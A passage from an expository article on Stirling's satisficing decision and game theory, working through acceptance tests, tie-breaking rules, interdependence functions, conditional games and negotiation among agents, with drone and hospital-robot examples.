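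Users of the analytic hierarchy process have long argued over a related problem, rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. Aires and Ferreira (2018), in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, trace the discussion to Belton and Gear, who in 1983 proposed dividing each score by the largest score instead of the sum. For the drone, this would make the twenty copies of C harmless, since none of them sets a new maximum. Route F would still lower the standard, because its 300 Wh would become the new maximum for energy. The change would also create a new fault in Stirling's test, because at q = 1 the option with the greatest benefit would pass whatever its cost. Its benefit score would always be 1, and no cost score can exceed 1.

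The shares depend on the totals for the whole list, which casts doubt on the claim that the comparison is intrinsic. Stirling and Moon say that the test needs only quantities associated with the option itself.

The best defence is that the other options affect the test only through the average Σs/Σr, which serves as an exchange rate between benefit and cost. The test doesn't rank the options against one another, and adding F doubles all five ratios, which leaves their order unchanged. If the designer fixes the exchange rate beforehand, the result no longer depends on the other options. At 0.67 welds per Wh, route A fails whether or not F is on the list. The group's own definition of intrinsic rationality requires gains and losses in the same units, and a designer who can meet that requirement has such a rate. If the designer has no rate, the method calculates one from the list, and the test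 then compares each option with the average of the options on offer.

A new option can reasonably change what counts as good enough. If a route could photograph 100 welds for 30 Wh, the operator would learn how little energy an inspection can take and might well stop being satisfied with E. Route F makes the standard more lenient without providing any such information.

### Removing dominated options

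Routes B and E both use 60 Wh and pass at q = 1, but B photographs 60 welds and E only 44, so there is no reason to fly E. Stirling and colleagues rule out options like E by also requiring that no other option offer more benefit without a higher cost, or a lower cost without less benefit. They call an option that passes both tests a "satisficing equilibrium". The name can confuse readers who know Nash equilibria, because a single agent has no other players to respond to. The second condition is closer to Pareto optimality, with benefit and cost in place of two people's interests.

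On the drone's list, B dominates E, and C dominates D because it photographs more welds with less energy. A, B and C are undominated. A fails the acceptance test at q = 1, which leaves B and C.

Removing dominated options can never empty the accepted set. Suppose u passes the test and v dominates it, so that v has at least as much selectability and at most as much rejectability. Then

pS(v) ≥ pS(u) ≥ q · pR(u) ≥ q · pR(v),

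and v passes too. If another option dominates v, the same argument applies to that one. Each step improves at least one score and worsens neither, so no option can come up twice, and on a finite list the process must end at an accepted option that nothing dominates. It is not enough to know that every list has undominated options, which Tchangani points out, because an undominated option such as A can fail the test.

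This step compares options with one another, so it is extrinsic by the group's own definition. In the *Equanimity* chapter of his book, Stirling asks for it only if the decision maker has the time and resources. The chapter's two other criteria for the final choice are that the decision maker should be as certain as possible that the choice is adequate, and that the optimal decision, if there is one, should be among the accepted options.

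Stirling and Moon prove a version of this last criterion. They define the optimum as the option with the largest value of pS(u) − q · pR(u). This option passes whenever any option does, because its difference is at least as large as that of an accepted option, which is zero or more. The result may not hold for other definitions of the optimum. For example, an operator who wanted the most welds regardless of energy would call A optimal, but the drone rejects A at q = 1.

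### Picking one action

Neither B nor C dominates the other, so the drone needs a rule for trading welds against energy. Stirling and colleagues leave this to the decision maker's disposition. The decision maker can accept modest results when the budget is tight and need not sacrifice performance when cost doesn't matter. Tchangani lists four possible rules, citing Stirling's book. A fifth is to stop at the first acceptable option.

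| Rule | Drone's choice at q = 1 | What the rule maximizes or minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest selectability | B | Benefit, among accepted options |
| Lowest rejectability | C | Cost (minimized), among accepted options |
| Largest difference, pS − q · pR | B | Benefit minus weighted cost |
| Highest ratio, pS/pR | C | Benefit per unit of cost |
| First acceptable option found | B, C or E | Nothing |

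The first two rules are constrained optimization, since the drone maximizes or minimizes a quantity over only the options that pass the acceptance test. The test matters most when the drone chooses the option with the highest selectability, because without the test it would fly A.

If the agent picks the accepted option with the largest difference or the highest ratio, the acceptance test never affects the choice, because if any option passes, the best on the whole list by either measure passes too. Removing dominated options is also unnecessary under these two rules, at least when all the scores are above zero, because an option that dominates another has a larger difference and a higher ratio. Either rule therefore makes the agent an ordinary maximizer, and the test decides only whether it should act at all. At q = 1 it always should, because some option always passes.

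The two rules select different options for the drone because one uses net benefit and the other uses the ratio of benefit to cost. Wedley and colleagues explain that the project with the highest net benefit is the best choice when only one can go ahead, whereas the project with the highest ratio gives the greatest return on what is spent. The drone has only one flight, and B provides 40 more photographs than C for 48 Wh more energy. If the drone has no other use for that energy, C's high ratio is a poor reason to leave those 40 welds uninspected. The ratio would be a better guide if the drone could use the saved energy for several short flights like C.

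Which option has the largest difference also depends on q. B and C tie at q = 1.25, each with a difference of 0.05, and above that value the rule picks C. The designer's choice of threshold can therefore change the final action without changing the accepted set.

Tchangani tried the four rules on a student's choice among 14 cars. The student wanted sporty performance at an affordable price, so price was the cost, and acceleration, engine response, brakes and road holding were the benefits. Five undominated cars passed at q = 1. Choosing by the largest difference gave car 12, choosing by the highest selectability gave car 11, and the other two rules both gave car 6. Car 6 was the cheapest, at 13,841 euros, but it had the slowest acceleration, the lowest rating for brakes and the lowest selectability of all 14.

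The result for car 6 depends largely on how Tchangani scored the prices. He subtracted the lowest price from every price before converting them to shares, which gave car 6, the cheapest, a rejectability of exactly zero. With a cost of zero, it passes at any q, and no other car can have a higher ratio of benefit to cost. If he had used the full prices, car 6 would have had 5.7 percent of the cost and 3.5 percent of the benefit, and would have failed at q = 1. A small change in scoring can therefore change which car a tie-breaker selects.

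The list of options can also affect the final choice. Once adding the useless route F makes A acceptable, the highest-selectability rule picks A instead of B. If the designer adds five routes like F, the largest-difference rule also switches to A, whose difference becomes 0.275 against 0.267 for B. The lowest-rejectability and highest-ratio rules still pick C, since dividing all the costs by a larger total does not change their order.

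Stopping at the first acceptable option is the rule closest to Simon's. Stirling and Moon suggest it as a way to combine the two approaches, with their test replacing a fixed aspiration level. A drone that checks its routes in alphabetical order rejects A and flies B. If it checks them in reverse order, it accepts E and stops before checking B, which would have photographed 16 more welds for the same energy.

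The rule avoids maximizing, but it saves little work when the scores are shares, because the program must measure all five routes to get the totals before it can test the first one. If an exchange rate is fixed beforehand, the program can measure one route, test it and stop if it passes.

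## Describing how the agents' preferences depend on one another

Suppose two delivery robots in a hospital reach a doorway from opposite sides, and only one can pass at a time. Each robot may go or wait. The designer can't score "go" for one robot alone, because going works well only if the other robot waits. The designer also has to decide how much weight each robot should give the other's preferences. Robot 1 may be carrying an urgent blood sample, for example, while robot 2 is carrying clean towels.

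### Responding to preferences instead of actions

A payoff matrix gives robot 2 a payoff for each pair of actions, such as robot 1 waiting while robot 2 goes. That payoff is the same however much robot 1 wanted to go first. Stirling and colleagues say that with conventional utility, an agent must ask how its preferences depend on another agent's actions. They think it is more fundamental to ask how its preferences depend on the other agent's preferences.

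Under their approach, the designer can make robot 2 favour waiting if robot 1 favours going, and going if robot 1 favours waiting. If robot 1 carries towels the next day and would rather wait, robot 2 switches to favouring going without being reprogrammed. The group later used the same idea to let simulated aircraft give way to one another.

A conventional designer could instead build the concern for others into the payoffs, for example by giving robot 2 a bonus whenever the blood sample gets through. Stirling and Moon dismiss this as a device to "trick individual rationality" into behaviour that looks unselfish. But conventional theory offers more than they suggest, because it also lets the designer assign each agent a "type", such as urgent or not urgent, and make everyone's payoffs depend on everyone's type. The advantage of Stirling's approach is that the designer can write down directly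 how one preference depends on another, and then calculate the consequences for the whole group.

### The interdependence function

A single mass function, the interdependence function, describes all of these dependencies. Each agent appears in it twice, once as selecting an action for the sake of success and once as rejecting an action to save resources. Let u be a combination of actions, one for each agent, that the agents might select, and let v be a combination that they might reject. The entry pSR(u, v) is the share of support for jointly selecting u and rejecting v. The robots have four pairs of actions to select and the same four to reject, which makes 16 entries that sum to one.

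A single function is needed because one agent's costs can affect what another selects. If robot 1's battery is so low that it strongly rejects waiting, robot 2 might favour waiting for that reason. Two separate functions, one for benefits and one for costs, could not represent this link.

The group's scores come from summing the entries:

pS(u) = Σ pSR(u, v), summed over every v,

pR(v) = Σ pSR(u, v), summed over every u.

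These are the joint selectability and joint rejectability. The program finds robot 1's own selectability for going by adding the joint selectabilities of the two pairs in which robot 1 goes. It finds the other individual scores the same way. The same sums are used in probability theory to get each variable's separate distribution from a joint distribution.

### Building the function in four steps

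Few designers could fill in the 16 entries directly, because it is hard to judge how much support there is for selecting "robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits" while rejecting "both go". Stirling and Moon say that no general procedure exists for building the function, but they offer four guidelines.

As with the drone, the designer first defines the two scores. At the doorway, success could mean getting the more urgent delivery through without a jam, and cost could mean the risk of damage plus lost time. A jam counts against success and a dent counts as a cost, but they are different harms, so neither is counted twice.

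Next come the local preferences, which are the ones that the designer can state with some confidence. Robot 1 has the blood sample, so its selectability is 0.85 for going and 0.15 for waiting, whatever robot 2 prefers. Robot 2's preference depends on robot 1's, and the designer states it with conditional terms:

| | Robot 2 selects go | Robot 2 selects wait |
|---|---|---|
| If robot 1 favours going | 0.1 | 0.9 |
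| If robot 1 favours waiting | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The first row means that if robot 1 put all of its selectability on going, robot 2 would put 0.1 of its own on going and 0.9 on waiting. This condition is hypothetical, since robot 1 actually puts only 0.85 on going, and it concerns robot 1's preferences rather than its actions. The designer assigns a joint rejectability to each pair of actions, with 0.7 for both robots going and 0.1 for each of the other three pairs.

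The third step is to factor the function so that these local preferences appear in it as terms. The chain rule of probability allows this, because it builds a joint probability by multiplying an unconditional probability by conditional ones. For the robots it gives

pSR(u, v) = pS1(u₁) · pS2|S1(u₂ | u₁) · pR|S(v | u),

where u₁ and u₂ are the actions that robots 1 and 2 select, and the vertical bar means "if". The last term allows the costs to depend on what the robots select.

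Finally, the designer removes links that don't matter. If the costs of the four pairs are the same whatever the robots select, pR|S(v | u) becomes pR(v). In Stirling and Moon's three-agent example, agent 1's selectability at first depends on what agent 2 selects and what agent 3 rejects. If agent 1 is indifferent to agent 3's costs, the designer drops the dependence on what agent 3 rejects.

### The scores at the doorway

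Multiplying robot 1's selectability by robot 2's conditional terms gives the joint selectability. Both going gets 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085, for example, and robot 1 going while robot 2 waits gets 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765. Multiplying each of these by the four joint rejectabilities gives all 16 entries of the interdependence function, with robot 1's action first in each pair:

| Pair selected | Reject go, go | Reject go, wait | Reject wait, go | Reject wait, wait | Sum: joint selectability |
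|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, go | 0.0595 | 0.0085 | 0.0085 | 0.0085 | 0.085 |
| Go, wait | 0.5355 | 0.0765 | 0.0765 | 0.0765 | 0.765 |
| Wait, go | 0.0945 | 0.0135 | 0.0135 | 0.0135 | 0.135 |
| Wait, wait | 0.0105 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.015 |
| Sum: joint rejectability | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Adding up the joint scores for each robot's own actions gives the individual scores:

| | Selectability (pS) | Rejectability (pR) |
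|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | 0.085 + 0.765 = 0.85 | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Robot 1 waits | 0.135 + 0.015 = 0.15 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Robot 2 goes | 0.085 + 0.135 = 0.22 | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Robot 2 waits | 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |

Robot 2 strongly favours waiting, although the designer never gave it an unconditional preference. If robot 1 carried the towels and its selectability for going fell to 0.15, robot 2 would favour going, with scores of 0.78 for going and 0.22 for waiting.

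The joint scores also contain information that the individual scores lack. If the robots' preferences were independent, multiplying their individual selectabilities would give 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.187 for both going. The actual figure is 0.085, because robot 2 favours going mainly when robot 1 favours waiting. Stirling and Moon point out that, in general, individual scores determine the group's scores only if the agents' preferences are independent. They conclude that the method can represent a group's interests without treating the group as an extra decision maker.

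### What the multiplication assumes

Robot 2's selectability for waiting is an average of its two conditional preferences, weighted by robot 1's selectability: 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. In probability theory, this average makes sense because robot 1 would either go or wait, and the weights would be the chances of each. Here robot 1 has a single mixed preference, and the formula assumes that robot 2 responds to it with a mixture of its responses to the two extremes. A designer might instead want robot 2 to give way completely once robot 1's selectability for going passes 0.8 and to ignore robot 1's preference below that. These conditional terms cannot express such a rule, because robot 2's score always changes linearly with robot 1's.

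Stirling and Felin (2013), in *Game Theory, Conditional Preferences, and Social Influence*, accept that the chain rule needs a separate justification for preferences, since preferences are not beliefs. They prove that the rule holds if and only if three conditions are met. Influence must not be circular. Raising one agent's score for something, with the others fixed, must not lower the joint score. Finally, the joint scores must be the same whichever agent the designer starts from, a condition Stirling and Felin call framing invariance.

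Framing invariance is hard to satisfy even in the doorway example. If the designer started from robot 2, whose selectability for going is 0.22, robot 1 would need a conditional preference. To reproduce the same joint scores, it would have to put 0.085/0.22 = 0.39 on going if robot 2 favoured going, and 0.765/0.78 = 0.98 if robot 2 favoured waiting. But a robot that ignores robot 2 would put 0.85 on going in both cases. Stirling and Felin admit that the condition fails for a manager who would never consider an employee's opinions. This is a serious limitation, because the simplest way to use the method is to have one agent lead and another follow, and a leader may well ignore its followers. A designer can still multiply the terms and use the result if it works well in practice, but the theorem does not justify doing so.

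### How many numbers the designer has to supply

For N agents with m options each, the interdependence function has m^(2N) entries, because each agent appears in it twice. With three agents and three options each, it has 3⁶ = 729 entries. A conventional game of the same size needs 27 payoffs for each agent, or 81 in total.

Factoring does not reduce the work by itself. If every score depends on all the scores before it in the chain, the designer still has to supply 728 independent numbers for those three agents, and the 729th follows because the entries sum to one. The savings come from dropping links. In the last column below, every score after the first depends on just one other score:

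| Agents | Options each | Entries in the full function | Numbers needed with one link per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 729 | 32 |
| 5 | 3 | 59,049 | 56 |
| 10 | 3 | 3,486,784,401 | 116 |

The doorway takes six numbers: one for robot 1's selectability, two for robot 2's conditional terms and three for the joint rejectability.

Stirling and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible relationships grows combinatorially, but reply that multivariate probability theory, though it can be complex, "is not more complex than it needs to be." If ten robots all influence one another, any complete description of those influences will be long. The reply is less helpful to a designer who doesn't know which links matter. A designer who drops a link assumes that one agent's preferences don't affect another's, and the calculations won't reveal if that assumption is wrong.

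### Goodrich's return to aspiration levels

Michael Goodrich, a co-author of the 2002 paper, later chose a much simpler kind of satisficing for agents that learn. In *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2008) contrast Stirling's "substantial representational and computational infrastructure" with the minimal version that Simon used, in which an agent looks for a target payoff and a way to sustain it. Their agents play the same game repeatedly. Each agent knows its own actions and sees its own payoffs but may not know that other agents exist, so it has no information from which to build an interdependence function.

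The basic algorithm, which they took from earlier work, has two rules. If the last payoff was at least as high as the aspiration level, the agent repeats its action, and otherwise it picks an action at random. It then updates the aspiration level by averaging it with the payoff:

new level = λ · old level + (1 − λ) · payoff,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose two prisoners repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with aspiration levels of 4 and λ = 0.9. If both confess, each gets 2, which is too little, and each level falls to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. Once both levels are at or below 3, stonewalling together satisfies both prisoners and they keep doing it. If the levels are at or below 2, however, confessing together satisfies them as well, so the starting level matters.

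To remove this dependence, Crandall and Goodrich added occasional shifts in the aspiration level, which the agent learns to direct towards high payoffs. They prove that in any matrix game, with high probability, the new version's average payoff is close to the highest payoff the agent could guarantee with a single fixed action. When copies of the new version play one another, they reach nearly Pareto-optimal results in most games.

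The agents' aspiration levels come from experience, which partly answers the 2002 paper's objection that such levels are arbitrary. But the agents need many rounds to learn, and two robots carrying medical supplies should not have to collide repeatedly before they learn that one of them should wait. The interdependence function is better suited to a designer who already knows how the agents should treat one another and needs them to behave well the first time they meet.

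### Conditional games

Stirling kept the conditional preferences but made the two separate scores optional. In *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008) proposed a "social utility" that allows conditional preferences. Stirling presented a general extension of game theory for cooperative systems of agents in *Conditional Game Theory* (2011) and expanded it into a book, *Theory of Conditional Games* (2012).

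In a conditional game, each agent can have a single utility function instead of a selectability and a rejectability. An agent's utility depends on "conjectures", the complete outcomes wanted by the agents who influence it. At the doorway, robot 2's preferences could depend on what robot 1 wanted both robots to do, instead of only on whether robot 1 wanted to go. The program multiplies the conditional utilities, as before, and sums the result to get utilities for the group and for each agent.

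The specification is longer when agents have preferences over whole outcomes. Stirling and Felin illustrate this with a small version of the Ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a high or low share of some money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The proposer needs four values, one for each outcome, and the responder needs sixteen, four for each outcome that the proposer might want. For N agents with m options each, the joint function has m^(N²) entries, which is 19,683 for three agents with three options each. Stirling and Felin call the task of specifying every preference "potentially intractable".

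Their remedy, which they call dissociation, lets an agent ignore parts of the outcomes. In the Ultimatum example, each player has preferences only about its own action, and the responder's depend only on which offer the proposer favours. The doorway example has the same simple form. Two numbers then describe the Ultimatum players, one for the proposer's greed and one for the responder's readiness to take offence. For some combinations of these numbers, the best outcome for the group consists of the best action for each player, and for the rest the two conflict.

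The acceptance test remained part of the theory but lost its central place. The index of the 2012 book still lists selectability, rejectability and a "conditional satisficing game". Stirling's *Theory of Social Choice on Networks* (2016), on how groups of connected agents form collective preferences, also has a chapter on satisficing. But *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games* (Ross, Stirling and Tummolini, 2024) describes a version in which the analyst calculates the socially influenced payoffs and then solves the game with standard concepts such as Nash equilibrium. If no agent influences another, the theory reduces to ordinary game theory.

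Stirling and Tummolini (2018), in *Conditional Game Theory as a Model for Coordinated Decision Making*, still had artificial agents in mind. They defend the probability form because it prevents "subjugation", in which every combination containing an agent's favourite option scores worse than the same combination with any other option of that agent. An option's selectability is the sum of the scores of the combinations containing it. Robot 1's selectability is higher for going than for waiting, so the pairs in which it goes cannot all score lower than the matching pairs in which it waits. This guarantee is weak, because a single favourable combination satisfies it.

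Most of the later work concerns human groups. In 2021, Stirling and Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, extended the theory to agents who influence one another in a circle, which the 2013 conditions had ruled out. In 2023, they and Tummolini added choice under uncertainty. The 2024 paper applies the theory to social norms, with a simulation of four players deciding whether to contribute $50, $25 or nothing to a common project. Ross and colleagues call this a formal proof of concept, not an empirical theory of norms, and say the approach isn't useful for games played in sequence when the solution relies on fixed preferences.

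As of October 2026, the latest published development appears to be Ross and Stirling's *Mindshaping, conditional games, and the Harsanyi Doctrine* (2025). "Mindshaping", a term from recent work in cognitive science, means that people form their preferences jointly instead of guessing what others already prefer. Ross and Stirling use conditional games to help players find a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light.

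Conditional game theory has drawn some interest beyond Stirling's own papers. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* (2022) names it as one of the two most promising approaches to joint action between two people, alongside team reasoning, in which each person asks what the team should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry has a section on the same two approaches, but Ross wrote the entry, so it is not independent evidence that the theory has spread.

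## Finding an action that the group and each member accept

The doorway robots now have scores as a pair and as individuals, and the program can apply the acceptance test to both. Stirling and Moon define a satisficing game by its possible combinations of actions, its joint selectability and its joint rejectability. The game has two solutions. The jointly satisficing set contains every combination that passes on the group's scores. The other solution, which they call the satisficing rectangle, contains every combination in which each agent's action passes on that agent's own scores.

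With robot 1 carrying the blood sample, the tests at q = 1 give:

| Robot 1, robot 2 | Joint selectability | Joint rejectability | Ratio | Group accepts | Robot 1 accepts its part | Robot 2 accepts its part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, go | 0.085 | 0.7 | 0.12 | No | Yes | No |
| Go, wait | 0.765 | 0.1 | 7.65 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wait, go | 0.135 | 0.1 | 1.35 | Yes | No | No |
| Wait, wait | 0.015 | 0.1 | 0.15 | No | No | Yes |

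The group accepts both combinations in which one robot goes and the other waits. Robot 1 accepts only going (0.85 against 0.8) and robot 2 accepts only waiting (0.78 against 0.2), so the rectangle contains one combination, "1 goes, 2 waits". This is the only combination that the group and both robots accept.

### Why the two solutions can differ

Stirling and colleagues state that the two solutions coincide when the agents are completely independent of one another. This is not true in general. Suppose the robots work in separate buildings and each can take a lift or a ramp. The joint scores are then products of the individual scores, so a combination's ratio is the product of the robots' own ratios:

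| | Selectability | Rejectability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1, lift | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.00 |
| Robot 1, ramp | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Robot 2, lift | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.40 |
| Robot 2, ramp | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

At q = 1 each robot accepts only the lift. But the group also accepts "1 takes the lift, 2 takes the ramp", because robot 1's high ratio for the lift makes up for robot 2's low ratio for the ramp (2.00 × 0.60 = 1.20). If robot 1's ratios were 1.2 and 0.7 instead, no combination containing a ramp would reach 1, and the group and individual solutions would be the same.

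Independence guarantees agreement at q = 1. Each agent has at least one action with a ratio of 1 or more, and the product of such ratios is also at least 1, so the group accepts every combination of actions that the agents accept individually. Below q = 1, the group can reject a combination that every member accepts. For example, at q = 0.9, two actions with ratios of 0.9 each pass individually, but the group rejects the pair because the product of their ratios is 0.81.

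Stirling and Moon note that when the agents do influence one another, neither solution necessarily contains the other, so both tests are needed. The group's test alone can hide one agent's loss behind another's gain, a flaw for which Stirling and Moon also criticize cost-benefit analysis.

### The negotiation theorem

By Stirling and Moon's negotiation theorem, if every agent uses the same q and one agent accepts an action based on its own scores, the group accepts at least one combination containing that action.

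The proof starts from the opposite assumption. Suppose the group rejects every combination in which agent 1 takes action u₁. Writing v for the actions of all the other agents, this means

pS(u₁, v) < q · pR(u₁, v) for every v.

Adding these inequalities over every v gives agent 1's own scores, as it did at the doorway. The result is

pS₁(u₁) < q · pR₁(u₁),

so agent 1 rejects u₁ as well. An action that agent 1 accepts must therefore appear in some combination that the group accepts. The proof works for any pattern of influence among the agents, but a designer who writes the individual scores separately, instead of summing the joint ones, loses the guarantee.

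Stirling and Moon take the theorem to mean that every decision maker has "a seat at the negotiating table", but they acknowledge that it does not provide a combination of actions that suits everyone. The theorem covers one agent's action at a time, and the combination that includes agent 1's preferred action may require agent 2 to do something it rejects.

### A published example of disagreement

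Stirling and colleagues illustrate this with two agents. Agent 1 chooses between u and u′, and agent 2 between v and v′:

| Combination | Joint selectability | Joint rejectability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u, v) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| (u, v′) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 |
| (u′, v) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| (u′, v′) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

At q = 1 the group accepts (u, v′) and (u′, v). Agent 1 accepts only u, whose selectability is 0.28 + 0.40 = 0.68 against a rejectability of 0.60. Agent 2 accepts only v, whose selectability is 0.58 against a rejectability of 0.50. Their individual choices therefore give (u, v), which the group rejects. Each of u and v appears in a combination that the group accepts, as the theorem requires, but the two combinations are different. Most of u's selectability comes from its pairing with v′, and most of v's comes from its pairing with u′.

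Lowering everyone's q to 0.933 brings (u, v) into the group's set, since 0.28/0.30 is just above that value. The agents still reject u′ and v′, whose ratios are 0.80 and 0.84, so (u, v) is the only combination that everyone accepts. Stirling and colleagues treat the drop from 1 to 0.933 as a measure of how much compromise the agreement required.

However, this agreement is poor for the group because two other options dominate (u, v). By the joint scores, (u, v′) offers more benefit at the same cost, and (u′, v) offers more benefit at a lower cost. The group's second condition, which removes dominated options, would therefore rule out (u, v). The first undominated agreement comes at q = 0.84, when agent 2 starts to accept v′ and everyone can settle on (u, v′), but the agents miss it if they stop as soon as they agree on anything.

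### The doorway without the urgent delivery

Now let robot 1 carry the towels, so that its selectability for going falls to 0.15. A combination passes every test as long as q is no higher than the smallest of its three ratios:

| Robot 1, robot 2 | Group's ratio | Robot 1's ratio | Robot 2's ratio | Highest q that all accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, go | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.975 | 0.02 |
| Go, wait | 1.35 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
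| Wait, go | 7.65 | 4.25 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Wait, wait | 0.85 | 4.25 | 1.10 | 0.85 |

At q = 1 each robot accepts only waiting, but the group rejects "both wait". If the robots acted on their individual scores, they would stand on either side of the doorway indefinitely. Lowering q to 0.975 makes going acceptable to robot 2, and the group and both robots then accept "1 waits, 2 goes".

The concession is small. In terms of praxeic utility, robot 2 raises its weight on avoiding failure from 0.5 to about 0.506. Lowering q gradually for everyone selects the combination with the highest value in the last column, which is the combination whose smallest ratio is largest.

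The disagreement also points to a fault in the scores. Robot 2's rejectability for going is 0.8, of which 0.7 comes from the case where both robots go, even though robot 1 strongly favours waiting. The joint rejectability of both waiting is only 0.1, the same as when one robot goes and the other waits, although it delays both deliveries. Suppose the designer changes the joint rejectability to 0.5 for both going and 0.3 for both waiting, leaving 0.1 for each of the other two outcomes. Robot 2 then accepts going at q = 1, because its selectability of 0.78 exceeds its rejectability of 0.6, and the robots agree without any concession. The new scores also give the right answer when robot 1 has the blood sample. A designer who sees agents fail to agree in an easy case should check the scores before lowering q.

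### Does some q always bring agreement?

Stirling and Moon add a corollary that at least one combination satisfies the group and every member at some q from 0 to 1. They omit the proof as trivial, and setting q = 0 is enough to prove it. But agreement at q = 0 shows only that the agents are ignoring costs, because the test becomes pS(u) ≥ 0, which every action passes, including both robots driving into the doorway at once.

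Adding up the scores gives a more informative guarantee. Suppose N agents and the group all use the same q, no higher than 1, and no combination satisfies everyone. Then every combination either includes an action that its own agent rejects or fails the group's test.

Add the individual selectabilities of all the rejected actions to the joint selectabilities of the combinations that only the group rejects. Each combination contributes to this sum at least once, so the sum is at least 1. In the matching sum of rejectabilities, no combination contributes more than N times, so that sum is at most N. Every score in the first sum is less than q times its counterpart in the second, which gives

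1 < q · N.

Disagreement is therefore possible only if q is above 1/N. With one agent, this is the familiar guarantee that at least one action passes at q = 1. Two agents are guaranteed an action they both accept once q is lowered to 0.5, but ten agents have no such guarantee until q reaches 0.1. At that level, an agent accepts an action whose share of the cost is ten times its share of the benefit, which few designers would want a robot to do.

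Stirling and Moon therefore let each participant set the lowest q it will accept. If the participants reach a limit without agreeing, the game ends in an impasse. This would happen at the doorway if robot 2 refused to go below 0.98.

### Negotiation procedures

The theorem and corollary do not include a procedure for reaching an agreement. For that, Stirling and Moon refer to a companion paper, *Satisficing Negotiation for Resource Allocation with Disputed Resources* (2001), which they presented at a symposium of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. They treat negotiation as a search for options that are both individually and jointly satisficing, in which agents accommodate the group by lowering their caution indices. Their example is a dispute over resources that more than one agent wants.

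In *Satisficing Negotiations*, Archibald, Hill and colleagues (2006) illustrate single-round and multi-round protocols. They also calculate the negotiators' "attitude", meaning their degree of conflict or contentedness.

In their 2008 paper on social utility, Archibald and colleagues describe a stepwise procedure with a separate q for each agent and another for the group. It first finds the compromise set, the combinations that pass every test. If the set is empty, each agent lowers its q a little and the tests are repeated. An agent that reaches its limit keeps its q there while the others continue lowering theirs.

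The negotiation theorem needs the extra condition here that the group's q is no higher than the agent's. In the two-by-two example, agent 1 accepts u at q = 1, but a group with a q of 1.4 would reject both combinations containing u.

Separate values of q show who is conceding, and the outcome can depend on it. In the same example there are three ways to reach agreement from q = 1 by lowering a single value:

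| Who lowers q | New value | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The group | 0.933 | (u, v) |
| Agent 1 | 0.80 | (u′, v) |
| Agent 2 | 0.84 | (u, v′) |

An agent that lowers its own q ends up with the action it first rejected, so each has a reason to wait for the other to give way. A designer who controls a whole fleet can set the limits to prevent this. Agents with different owners might well set theirs high, and nothing in the procedure discourages them. Stirling and Moon concede that maximizing one's own benefit may be the only reliable approach when conflict is extreme, such as in games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

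If the compromise set is still empty when one agent reaches its limit, another agent's concession may be enough to produce agreement. Archibald and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an impasse is unavoidable at that point. At the doorway, robot 1 could refuse to go below 1 and the robots would still agree once robot 2 reached 0.975. If negotiation fails, Archibald and colleagues suggest that a smaller group may be able to break away and continue without the rest.

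Lowering q in a large step can produce more than one agreement. If everyone at the doorway lowers q from 1 to 0.8 in one step, the compromise set contains both "1 waits, 2 goes" and "both wait". Archibald and colleagues would first remove dominated combinations, which eliminates "both wait" because it has the same cost as "1 waits, 2 goes" and less support. If several combinations remain, the group needs a tie-breaking rule, as the drone did, and every agent has to apply the same rule to the same list. If robot 2 instead picked whichever of its acceptable actions had the higher ratio, it would wait, and the robots would be stuck again.

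### A different "satisficing equilibrium"

Economists have recently used the name "satisficing equilibrium" for an unrelated idea. In *Satisficing Equilibrium*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2026) give each player a whole number k. A combination of actions is an equilibrium if each player's action is among that player's k best replies to the others' actions. If k is 1 for everyone, this is a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes. A player whose k is 2 may use its best or second-best reply.

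In one of their examples, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Each receives the amount requested, plus 20 more if it is exactly one shekel less than the other player's request. There is no Nash equilibrium without randomizing, because at least one player can always gain by asking for one shekel less than the other or, if the other asks for 11, by asking for 20. With k = 2 there are three equilibria. In one, both players ask for 20, and in the other two, one player asks for 20 and the other for 19. When both ask for 20, each is using its second-best reply, since asking for 19 would have brought 39 shekels.

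Pradelski and Tarbush prove that all but a tiny fraction of games with many players have a satisficing equilibrium in which one player uses a second-best reply and all the others use their best. Only about 63 percent of games have a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes. For small values of k, some games have no satisficing equilibrium.

Raising k, like lowering q, relaxes the standard and allows more outcomes. But k counts how many of a player's alternatives are better, an extrinsic comparison of the kind Stirling's group wanted to avoid. Pradelski and Tarbush use no separate cost score and no test for the group. An action's rank doesn't show whether its benefit covers its cost, since the second-best reply may fail that test and the fifth-best may pass it.

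## Setting the agents' dispositions towards one another

The hospital robots avoid a jam at the doorway because the designer made robot 2 give way to urgent deliveries. Settings like this can determine the outcome of a game before the agents apply any test. In the satisficing version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two numbers chosen by the designer determine what both prisoners do.

The following sentences fit the order of payoffs in the standard game:

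| | Second stonewalls | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First stonewalls | 1 year each | First gets 10 years, second goes free |
| First confesses | First goes free, second gets 10 years | 5 years each |

Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, from 1 year to none or from 10 years to 5.

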